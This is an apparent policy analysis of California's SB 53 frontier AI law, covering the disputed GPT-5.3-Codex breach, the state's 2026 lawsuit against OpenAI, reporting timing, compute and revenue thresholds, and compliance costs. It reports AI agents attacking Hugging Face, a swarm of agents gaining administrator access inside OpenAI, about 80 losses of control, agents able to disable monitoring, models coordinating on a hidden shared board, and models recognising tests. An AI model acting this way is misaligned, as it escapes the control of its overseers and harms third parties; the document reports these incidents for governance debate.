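Other lawsuits may cost more. In August 2026 Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In November four campaign groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups couldn't have sued for SB 53's penalties, but the Unfair Competition Law lets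 private plaintiffs sue.

The groups rely heavily on public statements by the companies and their leaders. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that AI's future goes very badly at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's filing with the federal securities regulator before a planned share sale, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law, not SB 53, required that filing, but it shows how plaintiffs can use a compulsory disclosure for a purpose the company never intended.

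Reputation matters too, particularly to a company about to go public. Investors and large customers would probably care much more about a court's finding that a developer had lied about safety than about a $1 million fine. But someone has to prove the breach first, so the low chance of detection weakens this deterrent as well.

### The first alleged breach: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In that document, the company classifies its models by how dangerous they are and describes the safeguards each level requires.

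Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the release had broken the law, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If the framework did require them, leaving them out was a violation.

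OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said that the safeguards were necessary only when a high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

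The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode had read the documents and didn't think the wording was ambiguous.

Which reading is right could determine whether outsiders can check OpenAI's promise. OpenAI had publicly announced the high rating and argued that the extra safeguards weren't necessary. If the Midas Project is right about the wording, those statements come close to proving a breach. If OpenAI is right, the state would also have to show that the model could work independently for long periods, and the best evidence on that is inside the company.

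SB 53 gives no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and they could reasonably do the same with a framework, since the company writes it. But a framework isn't a contract, and a judge may hesitate to fine a company over wording that a reasonable person could read either way. Good faith would help OpenAI if the state accused it of making a misleading statement, but the law has no matching exemption for breaking a framework, so even an honest misreading could be a violation.

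OpenAI could also have easily avoided the dispute by rewriting the framework before the release and publishing the new text with a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". If OpenAI's explanation in the safety report added a condition, rather than only restating what the framework had always meant, it changed the framework, and a material change has to go through the law's procedure.

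The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. News accounts of Bonta's November lawsuit don't mention GPT-5.3-Codex or report any ruling or penalty under SB 53.

Supporters of the law can take some encouragement from how quickly the allegation emerged. Outsiders compared a new model with its developer's promises within about a week, and a mismatch could now have legal consequences that it would not have had in 2025. Confidentiality may be fair to a company under investigation, but without a public decision, other developers can't learn from the case how closely they have to follow their own wording.

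### The state sues OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also described a broader effort to monitor the AI industry's compliance with California's laws. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

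The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state says OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections during training and experiments, though it includes those protections in the models it releases. According to the state, OpenAI also assured the public that it strictly controlled these experiments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The state also alleges that a swarm of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

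The state says OpenAI admitted 80-odd losses of control to it, more than the company had made public or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In a statement quoted by CBS News, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That makes the other cases sound comparable to the attack, but an agent that gets past a restriction for a few minutes and harms nobody might also count as a loss of control.

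The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

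If these allegations are true, they make ARI's criticism that California had no routine way to check whether companies comply more serious. The state was formally investigating a well-known incident and had the power to issue subpoenas, but it says it still couldn't get a full account. SB 53 did not give it a quicker way to get answers.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. He told the Associated Press that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

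This last point has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems, and the news accounts mention no similar state suit against either. But that is a better reason to investigate them too than to drop the case against OpenAI. OpenAI might help its case in court by showing that its precautions were as good as any other company's, though the whole industry's precautions may be inadequate.

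According to IBTimes UK, the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, or about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the 2025 rate. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements, so the final sum is hard to predict.

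An injunction could matter far more because it could address the danger directly. A judge could order OpenAI to improve its testing environment or monitor its agents more closely, and could punish the company if it disobeyed. But judges aren't experts in containing AI agents, so the order's value would depend on whether the state could specify adequate safeguards.

No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported the filing. Bonta repeated his main accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

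### Did SB 53 help the state's case?

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of California's Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance section lets the state act against conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because a plaintiff can base a claim of unlawful business practice on the breach of another statute. But the penalties that IBTimes UK describes are those of the Unfair Competition Law, and NPR, the Associated Press and CBS News describe no claim under SB 53. On this evidence, the older laws are the main basis of the suit.

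Comparing the allegations with SB 53's duties suggests why the state might have preferred them.

| What the state alleges | Nearest duty in SB 53 | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | Follow the published framework | The policies must be part of that framework |
| It misled the public about its safeguards | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | The statement must concern a risk on that scale, and OpenAI could plead good faith |
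| It lost control of agents more than 80 times | Report critical safety incidents | Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury |
| It withheld information from investigators | None | SB 53 sets no duty to answer the Attorney General's questions |
| It tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | None, unless the framework promised them | SB 53 sets no minimum standard |

Critics can reasonably conclude that the state had to rely on older law. Its most important accusation is that OpenAI's testing was unsafe, and SB 53 does not prohibit unsafe testing. The state's nuisance claim rests on law that predates SB 53 and does not depend on what the company promised. IBTimes UK reports that California asks the court to weigh the potential harm from unsafe testing against its social value. If the court accepts that approach, the state could act under nuisance law against a company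 that followed an inadequate framework, which would answer Schoene's objection.

On a more favourable reading, published promises gave the state much of its evidence. To argue that a company deceived the public, the state needs public statements to compare with what the company did. OpenAI supplied both. The complaint relies on the company's assurances about monitoring and secure testing, and the Associated Press reports that Bonta also cited two of its later disclosures: the October report on agents that could disable monitoring, and research that found more capable models were harder to supervise.

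This is good evidence that disclosure helps the state enforce the law, but weaker evidence that SB 53 does. OpenAI chose to publish its account of the attack, and NPR reports that the company had begun voluntarily disclosing other incidents in the lawsuit. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI's dealings with the Attorney General's office. None of the accounts traces an important piece of evidence to a document that SB 53 required. OpenAI also made public assurances about its safeguards before SB 53 existed, so the state could probably have brought much the same case without the law.

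SB 53 may become more useful if companies become less open. OpenAI published detailed reports and then faced a lawsuit that used them against it, so a lawyer may well advise another developer to publish less. SB 53 would still require that developer to publish a framework and transparency reports, which the state could compare with the developer's conduct. But these documents can be far less specific than the reports OpenAI volunteered, and a vague assurance is harder to prove false.

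## Do the duties apply early enough?

Some critics of SB 53 say its main duties apply too late in a model's life. Even an honest, detailed report on a model's risks is of limited use if it arrives after the danger has begun. People also disagree about the timing of the law itself, which some consider premature and others overdue. Legislators could settle the first complaint by moving a reporting deadline earlier, but whether the law came at the right time depends on how fast AI improves and how fast a state can rewrite its rules.

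### From training to release

A developer usually trains a model, tests it, lets its staff use it for research and programming, and then releases it. These stages overlap, and a company can use a model internally for months or never release it. For a large frontier developer, SB 53's duties apply roughly as follows.

| Stage | Main duty | Who learns about this particular model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Follow the published framework, including its measures to protect unreleased weights | Nobody outside the company |
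| Internal testing | Assess the model as the framework describes | OES, through a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use |
| Wider internal use | Follow the framework's rules on using a model "extensively" inside the company, and keep sending OES the summaries | OES |
| Release | Publish a transparency report before or at the same time | The public |
| After release | Publish a new report if the model changes substantially | The public |

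Incident reports can fall due at any stage.

SB 53 does cover the early stages of a model's development. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, which treats a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a large enough model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A company that violates its framework during training is therefore breaking the law.

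But a developer doesn't have to tell the state that it has begun a training run, or promptly tell anyone that a model has crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds in a test. The vetoed SB 1047 would have applied earlier, requiring a comprehensive set of safety protocols before training, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The summaries for OES cover "any assessment" the developer makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, so their value depends on how often and how thoroughly the developer chooses to assess that risk. The statute also gives OES no express power to reject a developer's choice to leave more than three months between summaries.

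Suppose a developer sends its summary on 1 April and starts using a powerful new model internally the next day. OES may not hear about that model until 1 July. If the developer releases it on 1 June, the public will read about its risks a month before the next confidential summary is due to OES.

A transparency report can be due before a model's general launch, because even limited outside access can count as deployment. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of vetted organisations access to Mythos, which would normally have been enough to require a report.

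### Why critics worry about the earlier stages

A report published at release comes too late to warn anyone about dangers that arise before release. Developers often test a model before they have finished its safeguards, or switch the safeguards off to see what it can do. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and the model may have access to the company's computers.

The Hugging Face attack is the obvious case from 2026, since one of the models involved was unreleased. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that before the attack OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it detected this only after the attack. Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model in training, so the public had no document in which to look for the problem.

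An earlier deadline might not have revealed the message board either, because OpenAI could not have reported something it hadn't noticed. It could have told the state how it isolated its models and who was monitoring them, and an expert reading that might have asked useful questions. But someone would probably have had to inspect the training environment to find the board, so the case is better evidence for outside scrutiny during training than for requiring the same summaries sooner.

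Models are getting better at recognising tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. If so, even a developer that tests conscientiously and publishes on time may have little to report about the most worrying behaviour.

The value of an early warning also depends on whether anyone can act on it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with federal export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after federal officials judged that it had similar capabilities. SB 53 gives OES no power to delay a release and no express permission to share the summaries on internal use with the federal government. The state could therefore have a relevant warning while the federal officials with the power to act on it had to find out some other way.

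California's government now wants oversight to start earlier. In November 2026, it recommended independent safety testing and verification of companies at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would be a much bigger change than an earlier deadline, and it supports the critics' view that scrutiny at release isn't enough.

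### Trade secrets and security

A late amendment took risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. According to the committee, it was one of several amendments meant to address opponents' concerns.

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. An assessment of an unreleased model could reveal to competitors what a company is about to launch and to thieves which weights are worth stealing. If it described a safeguard that had failed, attackers could try the same method before the company fixed it. Wiener's statement to the committee presented redaction as a way to protect intellectual property. R Street's warning about exposing security weaknesses applies even more to a model whose protections are unfinished.

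These arguments mostly support delaying publication. Competitors know about a model once it has been released, and a description of a weakness is less useful to an attacker once the company has repaired it. California could require developers to publish their internal-use summaries after a six-month delay, with the redactions that SB 53 already allows in public documents. Some details, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, would have to stay secret for much longer.

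Secrecy also doesn't explain why the state receives so little, since OES must already keep these summaries confidential. A breach at OES could do more harm if the office held full assessments. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the most sensitive material at the company and letting officials read it there, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose the schedule.

### Did the law come too soon?

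Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called SB 53 "modest but reasonable" and warned that stronger regulation would risk "regulating too quickly and damaging innovation", according to Global News Insight's *California’s landmark frontier AI law to bring transparency*. He therefore does not belong among the critics who thought SB 53 itself premature.

Robert Trager, who co-directs Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly told the same outlet that disclosure is needed while the science of evaluating AI models is still underdeveloped. If nobody can reliably test whether a model is dangerous, requiring it to pass a particular test may give false comfort, but legislators can still ask a company which tests it ran and what it found.

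The same thinking influenced the bill's drafting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that an earlier version delayed compulsory audits until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Later amendments removed the audits altogether. This is harder to justify on those grounds, because a distant deadline might have encouraged the industry to develop.

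The immature science is a strong objection to detailed safety rules but a weak one to disclosure. A company can describe an imperfect test honestly, and the state can learn more from such descriptions when the methods are unsettled. The remaining argument for waiting is that even a modest law can entrench the wrong definitions. SB 53 arguably did this with its definition of a critical safety incident, but legislators knew enough in 2025 to draft it more broadly.

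### Did it come too late?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and SB 53's duties began fifteen months later. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and California had not yet published its first annual summary of incidents.

Starting SB 53 a year earlier would not by itself have prevented that attack or made it reportable, because the definitions would have been the same. It would have moved the first official summaries, and the first recommendations on whom the law should cover, forward to January 2026. Legislators might then have noticed sooner that few events met the definition of an incident. Losing that chance is a drawback of the later start, but only if companies had something to report in 2025 and legislators would have read the results.

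Ball fears hasty regulation, but his writing also supports the view that the present rules leave too much to trust. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that society relies mostly on faith in the leading companies for the automation of AI research to go well. He points to the lack of safety and security standards for frontier models, and of any testing requirements for AI systems built by other AI systems.

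### How fast the law can adapt

SB 53 requires yearly reviews of company frameworks and of the law's own definitions. Whether that is often enough depends on how much AI can change in a year.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks therefore at least tripled in a year. At that rate, it would grow by roughly 30% between the quarterly summaries and triple between annual reviews.

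This figure covers programming, one of the areas where AI has improved most, and the same models still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. Models that can complete longer tasks are also not necessarily more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically.

OpenAI's own danger ratings give a second measure. Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, issued in early September, says that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex had become the first to reach "high" only seven months before Astra reached "critical", which is less than one annual review cycle. But OpenAI defines these levels and decides when a model reaches them, and they aren't evenly spaced, so the interval is better evidence of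 how quickly a company may need new safeguards than of how fast AI is progressing in general.

Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year, and Anthropic's frequent revisions of its voluntary policy suggest that some will do so more often. Transparency reports keep up with the technology because each new model requires one.

The state is much slower, because the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and the legislature would then have to pass a bill. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer more quickly, by regulation, but late amendments replaced this power with the yearly recommendations.

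SB 53 was proposed in January 2025 and took effect almost a year later. On the same timetable, an amendment based on the first recommendations would apply from January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed the original law. If the tripling continued until then, AI agents would be completing tasks about twelve times as long as when he signed it. The legislature could move faster by passing an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

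The scope of the state's review is a bigger problem than its frequency. SB 53 requires the department to consider only who and which models the law covers, not what counts as a critical safety incident. Legislators can still change that definition without a scheduled review, and California published its November proposals before the first one was due. Serious incidents may prompt changes sooner than a scheduled review would, but a law meant to provide early warning shouldn't have to depend on them.

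### The lawmakers ask for a pact

In September 2026 the sponsors of all three state laws publicly acknowledged that government might not keep up. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026) called on every frontier AI company to immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The framework would be meant to pace development until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

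The letter, dated 3 September, was signed by Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois. In his press release, Wiener attributed the timing to OpenAI's unveiling of GPT-6 Astra and the new findings about the Hugging Face attack.

The lawmakers turned to the companies because AI's advances were "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They also wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". This is a major concession, because if it is right, laws that require companies to publish their safety practices can't prevent the disaster the lawmakers fear most, though such laws may help in other ways. The lawmakers were trying to put pressure on companies, which may be partly why their wording was so strong.

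They did not concede that their laws were a mistake. New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect, and the letter explicitly rejects a pact as a replacement for action by states, the federal government or international bodies. It also addresses a problem that disclosure was unlikely to solve, since a company may know exactly how dangerous the race is and still keep racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why: no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals.

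SB 53 could strengthen such a pact. If companies wrote their pacing commitments into their frameworks, breaking those commitments would violate state law. A company could still withdraw its commitment, but only publicly. The law would be less helpful for checking compliance, because verifiers would need information about training and internal use, which SB 53 keeps out of public view.

The letter leaves the companies to work out what to limit, how to measure whether safety has caught up, and who would choose the verifiers. It also doesn't address whether competition law would let rivals agree to hold back their products. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed in July, stated that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop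 them. If the signatories are right, companies could start negotiating immediately but could not yet deliver everything the lawmakers wanted.

Some industry leaders soon offered support. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among the leaders who said in September that AI development needed to slow down. It lists obstacles including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. State lawmakers have little influence over most of these obstacles, which may be why the lawmakers wrote a letter instead of a bill.

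### When AI does the research

The timing problem would be worst if AI systems took over the work of developing better AI. A company could use one model internally to build a second, and the second to build a third, and it would not have to publish a transparency report as long as it released none of them. If each generation took a month, the company could replace a model twice before OES received the quarterly summary describing it.

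The summary might not mention the acceleration either, because rapid automated research isn't one of the three routes to catastrophe that SB 53 recognises. A developer would have to address it only if it foresaw that the research could lead to harm by one of those routes, and the speed of the research makes such harm harder to foresee.

In a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to respond to new challenges from recursive self-improvement, by which they mean AI that fully automates AI research and development. They don't claim that SB 53's existing duties would be enough.

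California's November recommendations include the power to cap the development and use of such systems, and more transparency about automated research. They are not binding and need the legislature's approval, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes. To use a cap in time, officials would need to know how much of its research a company had already automated, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell them.

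## Do the laws bind the right companies, and at what cost?

Critics disagree about whether SB 53 covers too little or too much. Some want it to cover smaller models and more ordinary harms, while investors and trade groups say it already burdens companies that California should leave alone. Both arguments concern two thresholds in the statute. A model counts as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its developer counts as large if it has more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

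### Everyday harms

In October 2025, Global News Insight reported that SB 53 left out smaller models, even though people use them for risky purposes such as companionship, therapy and criminal investigation. Its main example was a lawsuit over teenager Adam Raine's death by suicide that April. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him during months of conversations. The outlet noted that the law does not regulate the model he used.

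SB 53 would not have covered his death even with a lower compute threshold, because the law applies only to mass harm from a single incident. According to CSIS, the EU's rules can count a single death or a violation of fundamental rights as a serious incident.

Robert Trager of Oxford told Global News Insight that the largest models are a place to start, and that researchers can meanwhile study AI companions and work out best practices. This is a reasonable division of labour because measures to protect lonely teenagers, such as parental controls, have little in common with measures to stop terrorists, such as guarding a model's weights.

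States have passed separate laws. Illinois limited the use of AI for therapy in August 2025. A year later, California's legislature passed SB 1119, which would require age checks, risk assessments and parental controls for companion chatbots. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes the bill in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The drawback is that legislators usually write such laws only after somebody has been hurt.

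### What a compute threshold misses

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, and then signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators have good reasons to use a computation threshold. Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how much computation it will take, but nobody knows what a model can do until people have tested it. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models.

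But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the amount needed each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would be covered. By 2029 a developer could train an equally capable model with 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the threshold, and it would not be covered. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it, and that computation isn't part of training.

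Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a purported cost of only $6 million, although the whole effort seems to have cost much more. Legislators later removed the clause, which left distilled models uncovered, though keeping it would not have covered newer techniques.

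Open models, which anyone can download and run, make the gap more serious. In August 2026, according to The Next Web, Lehane told the Guardian that open models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones. He has an interest in saying so, since OpenAI sells the superior models that he went on to argue defenders will need. In his September post he played the threat down a little, writing that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. But if a frontier model could help with a serious attack in January, an open model that matches it in September can help just as much, and its developer can't withdraw it from people who have already downloaded it.

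SB 53 doesn't exempt open models, so a developer that trains one with enough computation would still have to publish a transparency report. That requirement would be difficult to enforce against a company in China.

### Nobody outside can count the operations

A threshold is also hard to enforce if outsiders can't tell who has crossed it. SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to state how much computation was used in training, so outsiders rely on estimates, such as those from the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, CSIS found only three models on Epoch's list above 10^26 operations: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. Around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26.

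CSIS concludes that in practice SB 53 would cover only those three models and their two developers. This is probably wrong. Anthropic has no model on the list of three, yet it has published a compliance framework for the law. When a watchdog accused OpenAI of a breach over GPT-5.3-Codex, which is also not on the list, OpenAI reportedly responded that it had complied, not that the model was too small. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as firms that a federal draft with the same $500 million threshold would cover.

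The more likely explanation is that Epoch could not confirm the figures for many recent models. When specialists disagree about whether a law covers two companies or five, the public can't be expected to notice that a sixth is covered but hasn't said so. California could fix this cheaply by requiring developers to tell the state when a training run passes the threshold.

The EU's rules cover more models. According to CSIS, their heaviest duties begin at 10^25 operations, low enough to cover all eighteen or so models on Epoch's list, and the EU's AI Office can add a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk. A draft of SB 53 had a weaker version of this power. If the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to report to the legislature with a proposal, but only a new law could have bound those developers. CSIS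 suggests that this provision might have addressed Newsom's concern about small models, but the legislature removed it.

### The case for a narrow law

Supporters reply that a narrow law spares small firms and concentrates on the companies most likely to build something dangerous first. This is a good reply if the purpose is early warning, because a dangerous new ability will usually appear in a frontier model before cheaper models catch up, which gives a state that monitors frontier models some notice. But that notice doesn't oblige later developers to do anything, so the reply is weak if the purpose is control.

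The revenue threshold is harder to defend on safety grounds, because revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply but is a poor guide to whether its model is dangerous. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no products on sale could train a frontier model without having to publish a framework. Because the threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue, a company that grew from $100 million in revenue in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

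These developers still have some obligations under SB 53, which reserves only certain requirements for large developers, according to White & Case's *California enacts landmark AI transparency law*.

### Should a state regulate how AI is built?

On the day Newsom signed the bill, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz praised its "thoughtful provisions" for start-ups but objected that it regulated how the technology is developed. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that the firm thought this approach could slow innovation and give the largest companies more market power.

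On this view, states should punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate how it is built. The view has some merit, because a hospital in Texas can follow Texas rules on how it uses a model, but a company can't train the same model in fifty different ways. A state that regulates training therefore regulates it for everyone, including people who can't vote there.

The argument would be strong against a law that told companies how to train their models, but SB 53 lets each developer write its own rules, so California's legislators impose rather little on the rest of the country. The Hugging Face attack also makes it harder to separate building AI from using it. OpenAI was running the agents itself, in a test, so rules about what customers do with AI would not have applied.

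### Start-ups and the "compliance minefield"

Jacobs reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned that SB 53 could discourage start-ups and encourage young companies to build elsewhere. One of the group's analysts also wrote that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and creates a "compliance minefield without clear standards", as quoted in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, a column by Albergotti (2025) for the news site Semafor.

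The warning about start-ups doesn't fit the statute well, because the main duties apply only to companies with both a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue. Few people would call such a company a start-up. Moving to New York or Illinois wouldn't help it, since both states have adopted the same thresholds. The law also includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to give start-ups and researchers access to computing power.

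A better example for the Chamber would be a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's very large open model. The statute counts fine-tuning towards the 10^26 operations, so the firm might reasonably wonder whether it has "trained" a frontier model. It might have to pay a lawyer to learn that, even if it has, its duties would be light and the penalty clause wouldn't apply to it.

The complaint about unclear standards has held up better. The first alleged breach of SB 53 depends on the meaning of an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's own framework, and nobody has publicly ruled on it yet. But OpenAI wrote that sentence. The complaint that the law penalises missing paperwork instead of harm describes what a preventive law does. A fine for poor documentation would be pointless after a disaster that killed more than 50 people.

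### What does compliance cost?

None of these objections includes an estimate of the cost of complying with SB 53. The largest figure in the wider debate comes from another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the total rests on the association's own assumptions.

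That number can't be used against SB 53. It covers state AI laws in general, including those on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes, and 94% of it depends on how many businesses would otherwise hold back from using AI. A rule that makes five developers publish safety documents gives other businesses little reason to delay using AI.

If a developer needed twenty people for its framework, reports and internal channel, at $400,000 each per year, it would spend $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.04% for one with $20 billion. The staffing figures are invented, and a company that already publishes system cards would need fewer extra people. But the difference in burden explains why a revenue threshold makes sense as economic policy, even though revenue is a crude guide to danger.

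Safeguards can cost far more than writing documents. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed tighter security in testing and training for "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53 requires safeguards like these only if the developer promises them in its framework.

### The slippery slope

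According to Albergotti, AI companies objected less to what the bill required than to the worse regulation they feared would follow. They compared it to the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970, which began as a simple requirement to protect the environment from development but, he says, led to long legal battles that made it hard to build anything.

The comparison with CEQA has a large weakness, because CEQA became a burden through lawsuits, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Private plaintiffs can still sue under other laws, as the four campaign groups did when they sued the leading AI companies in November 2026. If courts let such plaintiffs rely on breaches of SB 53, it will become more like CEQA.

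The companies that warned of a slippery slope were right that more regulation would follow. Within fourteen months Illinois had required annual audits, and Newsom had signed bills on auditors and recommended security standards. But this supports their objection only if the later measures are mistakes, and by the summer of 2026 one of those companies was asking California to regulate further.

### One rulebook or fifty

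The objection with the widest support is that companies will have to follow different rules in every state. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example was online safety, where some laws make companies verify a user's age while restricting the personal data they would need to do it.

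That conflict is real, but it doesn't involve frontier models. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois share their core definitions and thresholds, and a company can satisfy all three incident deadlines by meeting the shortest. Illinois's audit adds a cost but doesn't conflict with the other two laws. The patchwork objection is therefore much stronger against state AI law as a whole than against SB 53 and its copies. It would become stronger against these frontier laws if the states amended them separately.

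The failure of a Utah bill suggests that uniformity wouldn't satisfy every opponent. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed HB 286, which used SB 53's 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and set a 15-day deadline for incident reports. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the senate. It also contained child-protection duties that SB 53 lacks, so the White House may have had other objections.

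### OpenAI changes its position

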